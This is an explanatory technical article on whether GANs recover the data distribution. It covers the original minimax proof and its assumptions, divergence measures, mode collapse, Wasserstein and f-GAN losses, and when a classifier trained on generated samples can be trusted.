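# Do generative adversarial networks recover the data distribution, and when can a classifier trained on their samples be trusted?

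## What is a GAN, and what does learning a distribution mean?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning method for producing new data that resemble a given collection, such as new faces from a set of photographs. It has two neural networks: a generator, which turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given sample is real rather than generated. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They compared the generator to counterfeiters trying to pass fake money and the discriminator to police trying to detect it. They also proved that the ideal version of this contest has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly.

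*A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (Wang, 2020) treats each image as a point in space, so a one-megapixel greyscale picture is a point with a million coordinates. The training set is a finite number of points drawn from an unknown probability distribution, p_data. Two data sets count as similar if they come from the same distribution, or nearly the same one, which is different from requiring new points to be close to old ones. In Wang's example, the aim is a painting that a Van Gogh expert would take for a real Van Gogh she had never seen, rather than a slightly altered *Starry Night*.

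The generator G takes noise, a list of random numbers z drawn from a simple fixed distribution p_z (often the bell curve), and computes a sample G(z). Because z is random, G(z) is random too, and its distribution is called p_g. For example, if z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and G doubles it, then p_g is spread evenly between 0 and 2. For a real network, nobody can write p_g down. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, calls such a distribution implicit because we can draw samples from it but usually cannot compute how probable a given image is. GANs therefore learn by comparing samples.

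### The value function and the training loop

One number scores the contest:

V(G, D) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E_data is an average over real examples x, E_noise is an average over draws of noise, and D(x) is the discriminator's probability that x is real. Both logarithms are zero or negative, so V is never above 0. A discriminator that classifies every input correctly with near certainty brings V close to 0. One that outputs ½ for every input gives V = log ½ + log ½, about −1.39. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's parameters to lower it, though the generator affects only the second term.

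Goodfellow and colleagues' Algorithm 1 alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of m noise vectors and run them through the generator. Draw m real examples as well.
2. Average log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))) over the batch, and move the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises this average. The generator stays fixed.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the discriminator has had k updates.
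4. Draw m fresh noise vectors, average log(1 − D(G(z))), and move the generator's parameters one small step in the direction that lowers it. Now the discriminator stays fixed.
5. Go back to step 1.

The generator takes no real images as input, so all its information about the data comes through the discriminator, as a gradient that indicates how a small change in each generated sample would change D's output.

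In theory, one would train the discriminator to its optimum before each generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation and they expected it to overfit on a finite data set. They instead used one discriminator step per generator step (k = 1), which takes the least computation. The real examples used in training also differ from those in the theory, which assumes fresh draws from p_data. In practice, every batch comes from the same training set, as Li and Malik (2018) point out in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*.

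### Minimax solution and equilibrium

The 2014 paper writes the goal as min_G max_D V(G, D). The inner maximum is the highest score any discriminator can achieve against a given generator. The minimax solution is the generator that makes this maximum as low as possible.

An equilibrium is a pair of networks in which neither can lower its own loss while the other stays fixed. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, explains that a GAN needs this idea because it has two losses, whereas ordinary training minimizes one. Each loss depends on both networks' parameters, but each network can change only its own. In the basic version the two losses always sum to zero, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

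Suppose p_g equals p_data and the discriminator D outputs ½ everywhere. If only the discriminator changes, to 0.6 everywhere, V falls from −1.39 to −1.43, which is worse for the discriminator because it is trained to maximize V. If only the generator changes, V stays the same, because D outputs ½ for every input. The pair is therefore an equilibrium. Now suppose D still outputs ½ everywhere, but the generator produces only cats when the real data are half cats and half dogs. Changing the generator alone still has no effect on V, but the discriminator can now raise V, since a cat is more likely to be generated than real and a dog is certainly real. This pair is not an equilibrium, even though the discriminator's output is the same as before.

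### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Trained generators are never exactly right, so we need a way to measure their error. Suppose the real data are 0 and 10, each with probability ½. Generator A always outputs 0. Generator B outputs 0.1 or 10.1, each with probability ½.

The **support** of a distribution is the region where it puts its probability, roughly supp(p) = {x : p(x) > 0}. The real data have support {0, 10}. Generator A's support contains one of these two points, and generator B's contains neither.

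**Density** is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so P(a ≤ x ≤ b) is the integral ∫ p(x) dx from a to b. A distribution spread evenly from 0 to 4 has density ¼, and a draw lands between 1 and 3 with probability ½. Some distributions have no density. Each image in MNIST, a standard set of scanned handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but Wang suggests that the digits may lie on a surface of about 20 dimensions. Such a surface has zero volume in the 784-dimensional space of images, so a distribution confined to it has no density there.

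**KL divergence** is the average, over draws from p, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), with an integral in place of the sum for densities. Swapping p and q can change its value. For generator A, KL(p_data ‖ p_g) is infinite because A assigns zero probability to 10. The reverse, KL(p_g ‖ p_data), is finite because everything A produces occurs in the real data, and it equals log 2, about 0.69.

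**Jensen-Shannon divergence** (JSD) avoids the infinities by comparing p and q with their equal mixture, m = (p + q)/2: JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m). Swapping p and q doesn't change it, and it never exceeds log 2. For generator A it is about 0.22.

**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event: TV(p, q) = max over events S of |p(S) − q(S)|. For generator A, the event "the number is 10" has probability ½ in the data and 0 in the samples, so the distance is 0.5.

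**Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other: W(p, q) = min E‖x − y‖, where the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws x from p with draws y from q. Generator A's distance from the data distribution is 5, because half of its probability must move from 0 to 10. Generator B's distance is 0.1, because all of its probability must move by 0.1.

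| Measure | A: always 0 | B: 0.1 or 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p_data ‖ p_g) | infinite | infinite |
| KL(p_g ‖ p_data) | 0.69 | infinite |
| JSD | 0.22 | 0.69, the maximum |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 1, the maximum |
| Wasserstein | 5 | 0.1 |

Generator B has the worst possible score on every measure except Wasserstein distance, on which it is nearly perfect and far better than A, which has lost half the data. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a similar example, with real data on a vertical line and generated data on a parallel line at distance θ. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shrinks as the lines approach each other. JSD stays at log 2 and total variation at 1 until the lines coincide, when both drop to zero.

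All these measures are zero only when the two distributions are equal, so learning the distribution exactly means the same thing under each of them, but nearly learning it depends on the measure. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for data confined to a bounded region, if KL divergence goes to zero then so do JSD and total variation, and if those go to zero then so does Wasserstein distance. The parallel lines show that Wasserstein distance can go to zero when the others do not, so a small Wasserstein distance is the weakest of these forms of "nearly".

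### Samples with labels

A plain GAN produces images without labels, so they are little use for training a classifier. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) fed the class label to both networks as an extra input. For MNIST, the label was a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the chosen digit's position and 0 elsewhere. The generator combined this label with 100 random numbers to produce a 784-pixel image. The discriminator received the image and label together, so it could learn to reject a convincing 7 labelled 3. The value function has the same form as before, but p_data and p_g are now distributions over pairs of an image x and a label y.

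To build a labelled data set, one picks a class, draws noise, runs the generator and stores the result under that class, without anyone checking the image. The label records what the user requested, and the image may not match it. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) notes that in conditional GANs some labels lose their connection with the images.

A downstream classifier is a classifier trained on such samples and meant for use on real data. One reason to want one is that labels are expensive, and as Goodfellow notes, deep learning typically needs extremely many labelled examples. A conditional generator supplies any number of them without further work by annotators, though it needs labelled examples for its own training. Data can also be scarce. Wang contrasts ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million photos, with the paintings of Van Gogh, of which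 there are on the order of 100. A GAN trained on so few paintings would also have little to learn from. A third reason is privacy, since a hospital that may not release patients' scans might release generated ones instead. This protects the patients only if the generator has not memorised their scans.

The simplest way for generated training data to differ from real data is covariate shift, in which the inputs occur with different frequencies (p_g(x) ≠ p_data(x)) but the correct label for each input stays the same (p_g(y | x) = p_data(y | x)). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of training on photographs of cats and dogs and testing on cartoons of them. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) distinguishes covariate shift from a shift in class proportions. With a conditional generator, the user can set the proportion of cat images but not how often different kinds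 of cat appear among them.

Generated data doesn't always fit the definition of covariate shift, however. Wrong labels violate it, and omissions can too where classes overlap. Suppose that 60% of real handwritten digits with a certain shape are 4s and 40% are 9s. If the generator produces that shape only with the label 4, the relationship between input and label has changed as well as the distribution of inputs.

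### Three meanings of success

People who say that a GAN "works" may mean that its samples look real, that p_g equals p_data, or that the samples are good enough for some task. Equality is the strongest of these claims, and either of the others can hold without it. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019) argues that if a model captures the data distribution, its samples could replace the real data in any downstream task and give the same result.

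A generator can produce realistic samples without having learned the distribution. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a lookup table that stores training images and returns one at random. Its samples are convincing because they are real images, but it assigns zero probability to any image outside the table. A generator that has dropped whole categories (mode collapse) can also pass a visual check, because a person who can spot a bad sample would still struggle to notice what never appears. Li and Malik argue that for this reason the field shifted, largely unnoticed, from trying to learn the distribution to trying to make pleasing pictures.

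Synthetic images can also be useful for training a classifier without matching the data distribution. *Dataset Distillation* (2018) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with fixed starting weights reached 54% accuracy on real test images after training on a hundred synthetic images, which were optimised for training and not made by a GAN. Training on the full dataset gave 80%. The hundred images don't come close to representing the distribution of natural photographs, but they contain much of the information this task needs. Theis and colleagues give a more extreme theoretical example, in which a model produces white noise 99% of the time and samples from a good model otherwise, yet can classify real images almost as well as the good model alone. That classification uses the model's own label probabilities, so the argument doesn't apply to a new classifier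 trained on its samples.

The accuracy of a classifier trained on generated samples depends on where the generator goes wrong. Suppose real inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, with the label "high" above 5 and "low" below, and the classifier learns a single cut-off. Two generators each miss 80% of the real range and are at a total variation distance of 0.8 from the data, but every sample they produce is a plausible real input with the correct label. The first produces only numbers between 4 and 6. Given enough samples, the classifier puts its cut-off very close to 5 and is right on nearly all real data. The second produces only numbers from 0 to 1 and from 9 to 10. Any cut-off between 1 and 9 fits those samples perfectly, and a cut-off at 1 gets 40% of the real data wrong.

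## What did the 2014 proof show?

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that an ideal GAN recovers p_data has three parts. Proposition 1 gives the best discriminator against any given generator. Theorem 1 gives the generator that does best against that discriminator, and Proposition 2 gives conditions under which training reaches that generator.

### The best discriminator

Hold the generator fixed. The second term of V is an average over noise, but averaging over z and then computing G(z) is the same as averaging over samples x from p_g. Both terms then become integrals over x:

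V(G, D) = ∫ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

If D can be any function at all, its value at one point puts no limit on its value at another. The integral is therefore largest when the bracket is as large as possible at each x separately. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for D(x). The problem is now to maximise a log y + b log(1 − y) for y between 0 and 1. The slope is a/y − b/(1 − y), which falls steadily as y grows and reaches zero at y = a/(a + b), so the maximum is there. The best discriminator is

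D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

By Bayes' rule, if half of all inputs are real, D*(x) is the probability that x is real. D*(x) also gives the ratio of the two densities, because p_data(x)/p_g(x) = D*(x)/(1 − D*(x)). A classifier trained only on samples can therefore estimate this ratio at each point. In his tutorial, Goodfellow calls estimating this ratio the key approximation in GANs.

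The formula is undefined where both densities are zero, but the values of D there don't affect V. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues later proved in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) that D* is the only discriminator that maximizes V if p_g is positive almost everywhere.

### The best generator

Call the score against the best discriminator C(G). Putting D* into V gives

C(G) = E_data[log(p_data/(p_data + p_g))] + E_g[log(p_g/(p_data + p_g))],

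where E_g is an average over generated samples. The equal mixture m = (p_data + p_g)/2 turns each denominator into 2m, and each logarithm then splits into log(p/m) − log 2. The two −log 2 terms add up to −log 4. What remains is KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m), which is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence by definition:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which holds for all positive t, with equality only at t = 1. KL(p ‖ m) is the average of −log(m/p) over draws from p, so it is at least the average of 1 − m/p, and that average is never negative. KL(p ‖ m) can therefore be zero only if m = p almost everywhere. In JSD, m is the average of p_data and p_g, so if p_data equals m, then p_g equals p_data. C therefore reaches its minimum, −log 4 or about −1.386, only at p_g = p_data. It reaches its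 maximum, 0, when the two distributions don't overlap.

The derivation uses densities, which images on a thin surface may not have, but Wang extends the theorem to any distributions. The theorem also covers labelled samples, since x can stand for an image paired with its label. A generator at the minimum would then produce labels with the right frequencies for each image.

The 2014 proof shows that only one distribution p_g is a solution, but different generator networks can produce that distribution. For example, if z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the generators 2z and 2 − 2z both produce numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2.

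### A coin with two outcomes

Suppose the real data are tosses of a fair coin, so p_data = (0.5, 0.5) for heads and tails, and the generator produces heads 80% of the time, so p_g = (0.8, 0.2). The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.385 for heads and 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714 for tails. Tails are more likely to be real because the generator makes too few of them. The objective is

C = 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 + 0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 ≈ −1.285.

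This lies 0.101 above the minimum, and half of that gap, 0.051, is the JSD. Other generators compare as follows:

| p_g (heads, tails) | D* for heads | D* for tails | C | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.333 | 1 | −0.955 | 0.216 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.385 | 0.714 | −1.285 | 0.051 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.455 | 0.556 | −1.376 | 0.005 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 |

### Why there is only one equilibrium

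As in the earlier example of cats and dogs, if the discriminator always outputs ½, the generator's loss is the same whatever it produces, but the pair is not at equilibrium if the discriminator can improve. At p_g = (0.8, 0.2), the discriminator can raise V from −1.386 to −1.285 by changing its output from ½ to 0.385 for heads and 0.714 for tails. Heads then score worse than tails, so the generator can lower its loss by producing fewer heads.

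The same argument rules out every p_g other than p_data. In an equilibrium the discriminator must already be D*. If p_g differs from p_data, the generator makes too much of something and too little of something else, because both distributions add up to 1. D* is below ½ where it makes too much and above ½ where it makes too little, so the generator gains by moving probability from one region to the other. It has nothing to gain only when p_g = p_data and D* is ½ on all the data. (Where there are no data, D may take any value up to ½. A higher value would draw the generator there.)

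*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia et al., 2018) proves that this uniqueness holds even when the generator and discriminator can each be chosen at random from several networks. A mixture of generators produces another distribution, and D* is the only best discriminator against any given distribution.

### Convergence

Proposition 2 states that p_g converges to p_data if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step, and each update of p_g then improves C. The proof relies on convexity. With D fixed, V depends on p_g only through an average of log(1 − D(x)) weighted by p_g(x), so V is a linear function of p_g plus a constant. C is the maximum of these functions over all D, which makes it convex, so any local minimum of C is also a global minimum. At the current p_g, the slope of V with the discriminator held at D* is also a slope of C, so the generator's update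 can be computed without accounting for how the best discriminator changes with p_g.

However, the generator's steps must be small. In the coin example, cutting heads from 80% to 70% lowers V from −1.285 to −1.362 while D stays fixed. The discriminator then re-optimises and raises V to −1.344, which is still better for the generator than the starting value. If the generator instead moves straight to its best response, producing only tails, V drops to −1.899, but re-optimising the discriminator raises it to −0.955, far worse for the generator than at the start. The generator's next best response is all heads, then all tails again. Ge and colleagues show that this oscillation occurs for every two-outcome data distribution where both outcomes have nonzero probability.

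Wang considers Proposition 2 "not rigorous" from a purely mathematical angle. One gap is that C can improve at every step without approaching its minimum. For example, if a generator's share of heads goes from 0.8 to 0.75, 0.725, 0.7125 and so on, C improves each time, but the share never falls below 0.7.

Huang and Zhang (2022) give a rigorous counterpart in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*. They replace the separate steps with continuous motion. Each generated point moves in the direction that raises D*, at a speed set by the slope of D* at that point. They prove that JSD never increases along this path and that the total variation distance between p_g and p_data goes to zero. The proof assumes that p_data has a density that is positive everywhere and not too rough, which excludes data that lie on a thin surface, as the MNIST digits may.

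### What the proof assumes

1. The discriminator can be any function. Proposition 1 sets D(x) separately at each point, whereas changing one weight in a real network changes its output at many points at once. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly states the theorem for an "unrestricted discriminator class". A network of limited size may be unable to represent D*, and then it can miss differences that D* would detect.

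2. The generator can produce any distribution. Wang notes that minimising over all distributions is a different problem from minimising over those that some generator can make. Biau and colleagues call the case where the generator's family contains p_data "very special" and of no interest, because real data are too complex for it. Without it, the best the generator can do is the member of its family closest to p_data in JSD.

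3. The averages are exact. Training uses a finite set of examples, and if V averages over that set, the proof applies with the training set in place of p_data. The perfect generator would then return training examples at random, like the lookup table of Theis and colleagues.

4. The discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update. A single discriminator step (k = 1) does not guarantee this, but Goodfellow and colleagues expected D to stay near its optimum as long as G changed slowly enough.

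5. Each update changes p_g itself. Real training changes the generator's weights, and p_g changes only as a result.

Theorem 1 needs only the assumptions about the two networks' freedom and the exact averages. Proposition 2 needs all five.

If the generator cannot match p_data, there may be no equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, prove this for data from a bell curve centred on zero and a generator that can shift its own bell curve freely but cannot make it as wide. The generator's closest match is also centred on zero but is too narrow. Real data are then relatively more common far from the centre, so D* rises with distance, and the generator does better by shifting its curve away from zero. This makes the match worse, and the discriminator changes in response. The generator with the lowest JSD is therefore not part of an equilibrium.

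### The caveats in the 2014 paper

Goodfellow and colleagues said that in practice they optimise weights rather than p_g, that their networks represent only a limited family of distributions, and that using a network introduces "multiple critical points". These are settings of the weights where the slope is zero, which may not be the overall minimum. They still thought the networks reasonable to use, because such networks perform very well in practice despite the lack of guarantees. Their theory also doesn't cover a change they suggested to the generator's loss, which gives it a stronger gradient early in training.

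C can lose its bowl shape even when the generator has only one weight. Suppose the real data are 0 and 10 with equal probability, as in the earlier comparison of distances, and the generator outputs its weight w whatever the noise. At w = 0 and at w = 10 it reproduces half the data, and C is −0.955. At w = 5 it never produces a real value, so a perfect discriminator identifies every sample correctly and C is 0. The generator is therefore much worse halfway between two equally good weights than at either one. Averaging the two distributions instead of the weights would give 0 half the time and 10 half the time, which is exactly p_data. The proof assumes that training can move through such averages of distributions.

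The problem remains even if the discriminator is held fixed. *Convergence of GANs Training* (2021) gives a counterexample in which the original objective is still not convex in the generator's weights. Six months after the GAN paper, Goodfellow wrote in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) that in the non-convex case "the existing theory does not specify what will happen". He pointed out that each generator step lowers V for the current discriminator, but this V is only a lower bound on C, so the step may just widen the gap between the two. This happened when the coin generator switched to all tails, and V fell to −1.899 while C rose to −0.955. He thought such steps might explain why real GANs fitted their training data less closely than expected, but he had no evidence for this.

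The 2014 paper also warns of mode collapse, which it calls "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it may map too many values of z to the same x, and its samples lose their variety. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proves that against a fixed, continuous discriminator on a closed and bounded data space, a generator does best by sending all noise to a point where D is highest. Goodfellow's tutorial describes this as solving the problem in the wrong order. In min_G max_D V, the discriminator is optimized against each generator, which favours varied samples, whereas in max_D min_G V the generator is optimized against a fixed discriminator and can do best by producing a single point. Alternating gradient steps don't clearly favour either order.

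### Why an output of ½ proves little

Theorem 1 applies to the best possible discriminator, D*, which is ½ on all the data only when p_g = p_data. The discriminator in a real training run may be far from D*, so its output can settle at ½, as people who train GANs often hope it will, without p_g matching p_data.

Any discriminator scores at most C(G), so V(G, D) ≤ −log 4 + 2 JSD. Rearranging gives

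JSD(p_data, p_g) ≥ (V(G, D) + log 4)/2.

A trained discriminator therefore provides a minimum for the JSD. If it reliably tells real from generated, the two distributions certainly differ. If it outputs ½ everywhere, V is −log 4 and the inequality says only that JSD is at least zero, which is true of every generator. The 80% heads generator paired with a discriminator that has learned nothing gives V = −1.386, exactly the theoretical optimum. (In practice V is itself an estimate from samples. Computed on the training images, it can be too high if the discriminator has memorised them.)

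The average output is even less informative, because the average of D* over an equal mix of real and generated samples is always ½. Multiplying D* by the mixture's density gives p_data/2, which integrates to ½. In the coin example, D* averages 0.549 on real tosses and 0.451 on generated ones, so its overall average is 0.5 even though the generator is wrong. One has to look at the outputs for real and generated samples separately, and at how they are spread.

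*Learning Particle Physics by Example* (2017) describes this problem in a GAN trained to imitate images from a particle-physics simulator. A confused discriminator could also mean that both networks were undertrained or that the generator had collapsed. When the discriminator was not pre-trained, the confusion appeared in the first few epochs (passes through the data). The researchers therefore decided when to stop training by comparing two physical quantities, mass and transverse momentum, between real and generated images. This is better evidence than the discriminator's output, though it checks only those two quantities. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) reports that the objective can approach its optimal value while the generator covers only a small part of the real data's variety, which a discriminator of limited size may not detect.

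Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether trained generators and discriminators were at an equilibrium. They trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and on photographs of faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. If the discriminator had been constant, as in the theorem, the generator would have had no gradient. Instead, the generator's loss fell quickly in all six experiments, and its images lost all their quality.

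## How does the choice of loss change what is recovered?

The original GAN loss measures the gap between p_data and p_g as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, and later GANs use several other measures. A perfectly trained generator that could produce any distribution would match p_data under all of them. Real generators are trained in small steps and may be unable to produce p_data. The loss determines how useful those steps are and which distribution the generator learns if it cannot match p_data.

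### Thin supports and vanishing gradients

Most image generators, like Mirza and Osindero's, have far fewer inputs than outputs. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that the samples of such a network lie on surfaces with no more dimensions than the noise, so they fill zero volume in the space of images. Real images probably lie on a thin surface too. The two surfaces may cross, but after a tiny random shift of each, the crossing carries no probability. Similarly, two random curves on a sheet of paper can cross only at isolated points, and a random draw along either curve almost never hits one.

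A perfect discriminator therefore exists. It outputs 1 on almost every real image and 0 on almost every generated one, so JSD is log 2 and KL divergence is infinite in both directions, even if the surfaces are so close that nobody could see the difference. JSD therefore doesn't fall as the surfaces approach each other. The result excludes surfaces that coincide, as they would at p_g = p_data, so it doesn't contradict the 2014 theorem.

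The random-shift argument is less convincing for a generator that training has already moved towards the data, but an experiment supports its conclusion. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a standard GAN for images, for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. Its error fell quickly to zero even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and produced remarkably good samples.

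The generator learns only from the slope of D at its own samples, so it learns nothing from a perfect discriminator, which is 0 at and around those samples. Real discriminators are only nearly perfect, but Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that if D is within ε of the perfect discriminator, in both value and slope, the gradient of the original generator loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M limits how strongly the samples respond to the generator's weights. At ε = 0.01 this is about 0.01M. In the DCGAN experiment, the gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator steps. Proposition 2 requires the best discriminator before every generator update, but the updates shrink as the discriminator approaches it.

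The parallel lines from the earlier comparison of distances illustrate the problem. The real line stays at 0, and the generator has a single weight θ, the horizontal position of the generated line. JSD is log 2 for every θ except zero, so its slope at θ = 3 is zero and gradient descent stays there. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which has slope 1 for every positive θ. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent reduces θ by 0.1, so θ goes from 3 to zero in 30 steps.

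One remedy is to add noise to both real and generated samples before they reach the discriminator. Both distributions then have densities that overlap. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the JSD of the parallel lines depends only on θ/σ and falls smoothly to zero as the lines approach each other. The generator then matches a blurred version of the data, so Arjovsky and Bottou suggested gradually reducing the noise. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) describes a shortcut from Roth and colleagues that approximates the noise's effect by adding a penalty on the discriminator's gradient to the ordinary GAN loss.

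### The Wasserstein GAN

Arjovsky and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance. They proved that for a standard feed-forward generator, the Wasserstein distance to the data is continuous in the generator's weights and differentiable for almost all of their values. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) has neither property in general.

The definition of the distance involves a minimum over all ways of pairing real with generated points, which is far too expensive to compute for images. A classical theorem, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, gives the same number as a maximum:

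W(p_data, p_g) = max over f of E_data[f(x)] − E_g[f(x)]

The maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every two points, so the slope of f is never steeper than 1. When real points x and generated points y are paired to make the average distance between them as small as possible, that distance is W. The difference between the averages of f on real and generated points equals the average of f(x) − f(y) over these pairs, so it is at most W. By the theorem, some f reaches this limit. For the parallel lines with positive θ, it is minus the horizontal coordinate, which averages 0 on real points and −θ on generated ones. Without the slope limit, one could multiply f by any number, however large, and the maximum would be infinite.

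In a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a network called the critic serves as f. It outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and the value function has no logarithms. The critic is trained to increase the difference between its average scores on real and generated samples, and the generator is trained to increase the critic's score on generated samples. Arjovsky and colleagues used five critic steps per generator step. They argued for training the critic as close to its optimum as possible, because this makes the gradient more reliable and does not cause it to vanish.

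The critic's slope is hard to limit. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. A network with clipped weights can't be steeper than some constant K, which depends on its architecture, and a slope limit of K instead of 1 only multiplies the distance by K. But clipped networks can represent only some of the functions with that slope limit, so the critic may underestimate the distance by an unknown amount. Arjovsky and colleagues call clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" because a wide range makes the critic slow to train and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in deep networks.

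Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, confirmed these problems. Clipping pushed the weights to the two ends of the range, and on simple test distributions the critics learned only crude approximations of the best f. In a 12-layer critic, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping ranges they tried. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

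λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²], with λ = 10

Here D is the critic, and each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. The term pushes the critic's slope at those points towards 1. The method uses these lines because the best critic has slope 1 along the line between each real point and its match in the pairing of real and generated points with the smallest average distance. That pairing is unknown during training, so the method pairs samples at random. It also checks the slope only at sampled points and penalises violations rather than ruling them out, so the critic still only approximates the Wasserstein distance.

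The penalty made training much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random network designs and trained each one on small photographs, with the ordinary GAN loss and with theirs. They rated the results by Inception score, which rewards images that an image classifier labels confidently and with a variety of labels:

| Minimum score | Only the WGAN reached it | Only the ordinary GAN | Both | Neither |
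|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 147 | 0 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 104 | 1 | 5 | 90 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" compares the Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty to the standard GAN loss on a set of architectures. The set was chosen to show a regime where the method succeeds, and the paper says it isn't representative. On the same architecture, the two losses gave images of comparable quality. The Wasserstein loss helped mostly by letting more architectures train at all. The comparison used the Inception score, which doesn't measure the distance to p_data.

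The WGAN loss is also more informative during training. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments with photographs of bedrooms, the critic's estimate of the distance fell as the images improved. The corresponding JSD estimate for an ordinary GAN stayed flat or rose, often close to log 2, even as the samples improved. But the unknown factor K depends on the critic, so these estimates can't be used to compare models with different critics.

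It is less certain that a WGAN also avoids mode collapse. Arjovsky and colleagues saw no sign of collapse in their samples, and they argued that it can't happen if the critic is optimal, because collapse is the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator. But five training steps on a clipped network don't guarantee an optimal critic, and missing modes are hard to notice by looking at samples. A small Wasserstein distance doesn't rule out collapse. If 1% of the real data lie at a distance of 10 from the rest, a generator that drops them has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.1 from the data, the same as one that shifts every sample by 0.1.

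### f-GANs and the shared solution

KL divergence in both directions, JSD and total variation are all f-divergences, meaning each can be written as E_g[f(p_data(x)/p_g(x))] for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. For example, f(u) = u log u gives KL(p_data ‖ p_g). *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) showed how to train a GAN on any f-divergence, with the original GAN as one case. A discriminator T maximises E_data[T(x)] − E_g[f*(T(x))], where f* is a function computed from f, and the maximum is the divergence. These divergences depend only on the ratio of the densities at each point and not on the distance between points, so changing f doesn't solve the problem of thin supports. If the two distributions don't overlap, every f-divergence stays at its largest value, which may be infinite.

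The ideal versions of all these games have the same solution, p_g = p_data, because each measure is zero only there. In *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) add that smooth f-divergences nearly agree close to the solution, up to a constant factor, but can differ greatly further away. Nowozin and colleagues trained the same network on photographs of classrooms with three different divergences and got equally realistic images from each. They point out that the learned distributions differ only when the generator isn't rich enough to match the data.

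### When the generator cannot match the data

Suppose the real data are an equal mixture of two bell curves with variance 1, centred at +3 and −3, and the generator can produce only a single bell curve, G(z) = μ + σz. No choice of μ and σ reproduces the data, so training fits the single bell curve that is closest to the data under the chosen loss.

Forward KL, KL(p_data ‖ p_g), is smallest when the generator gives the real data the highest average log density. That average is −½ log(2πσ²) − E_data[(x − μ)²]/(2σ²), which is highest when μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the data. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each mode and 9 from the squared distance between each mode and the mean. This fit covers both modes but also fills the gap between them. About 25% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2.3% of the real data lie.

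Reverse KL, KL(p_g ‖ p_data), averages over generated samples instead, so it heavily penalises samples in the gap between the modes and gives no weight to real data that the generator never produces. Its best fit nearly matches one of the two modes, say with mean 3 and variance 1, so the samples all look real but half of the data are missing. Around that mode the generator's density is about twice that of the data, which makes the divergence about log 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.84 for the best bell curve centred at 0.

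| Loss | Mean 0, variance 10 | Mean 3, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p_data ‖ p_g) | 0.46 | 8.31 |
| KL(p_g ‖ p_data) | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| JSD | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Wasserstein | 0.94 | 3 |
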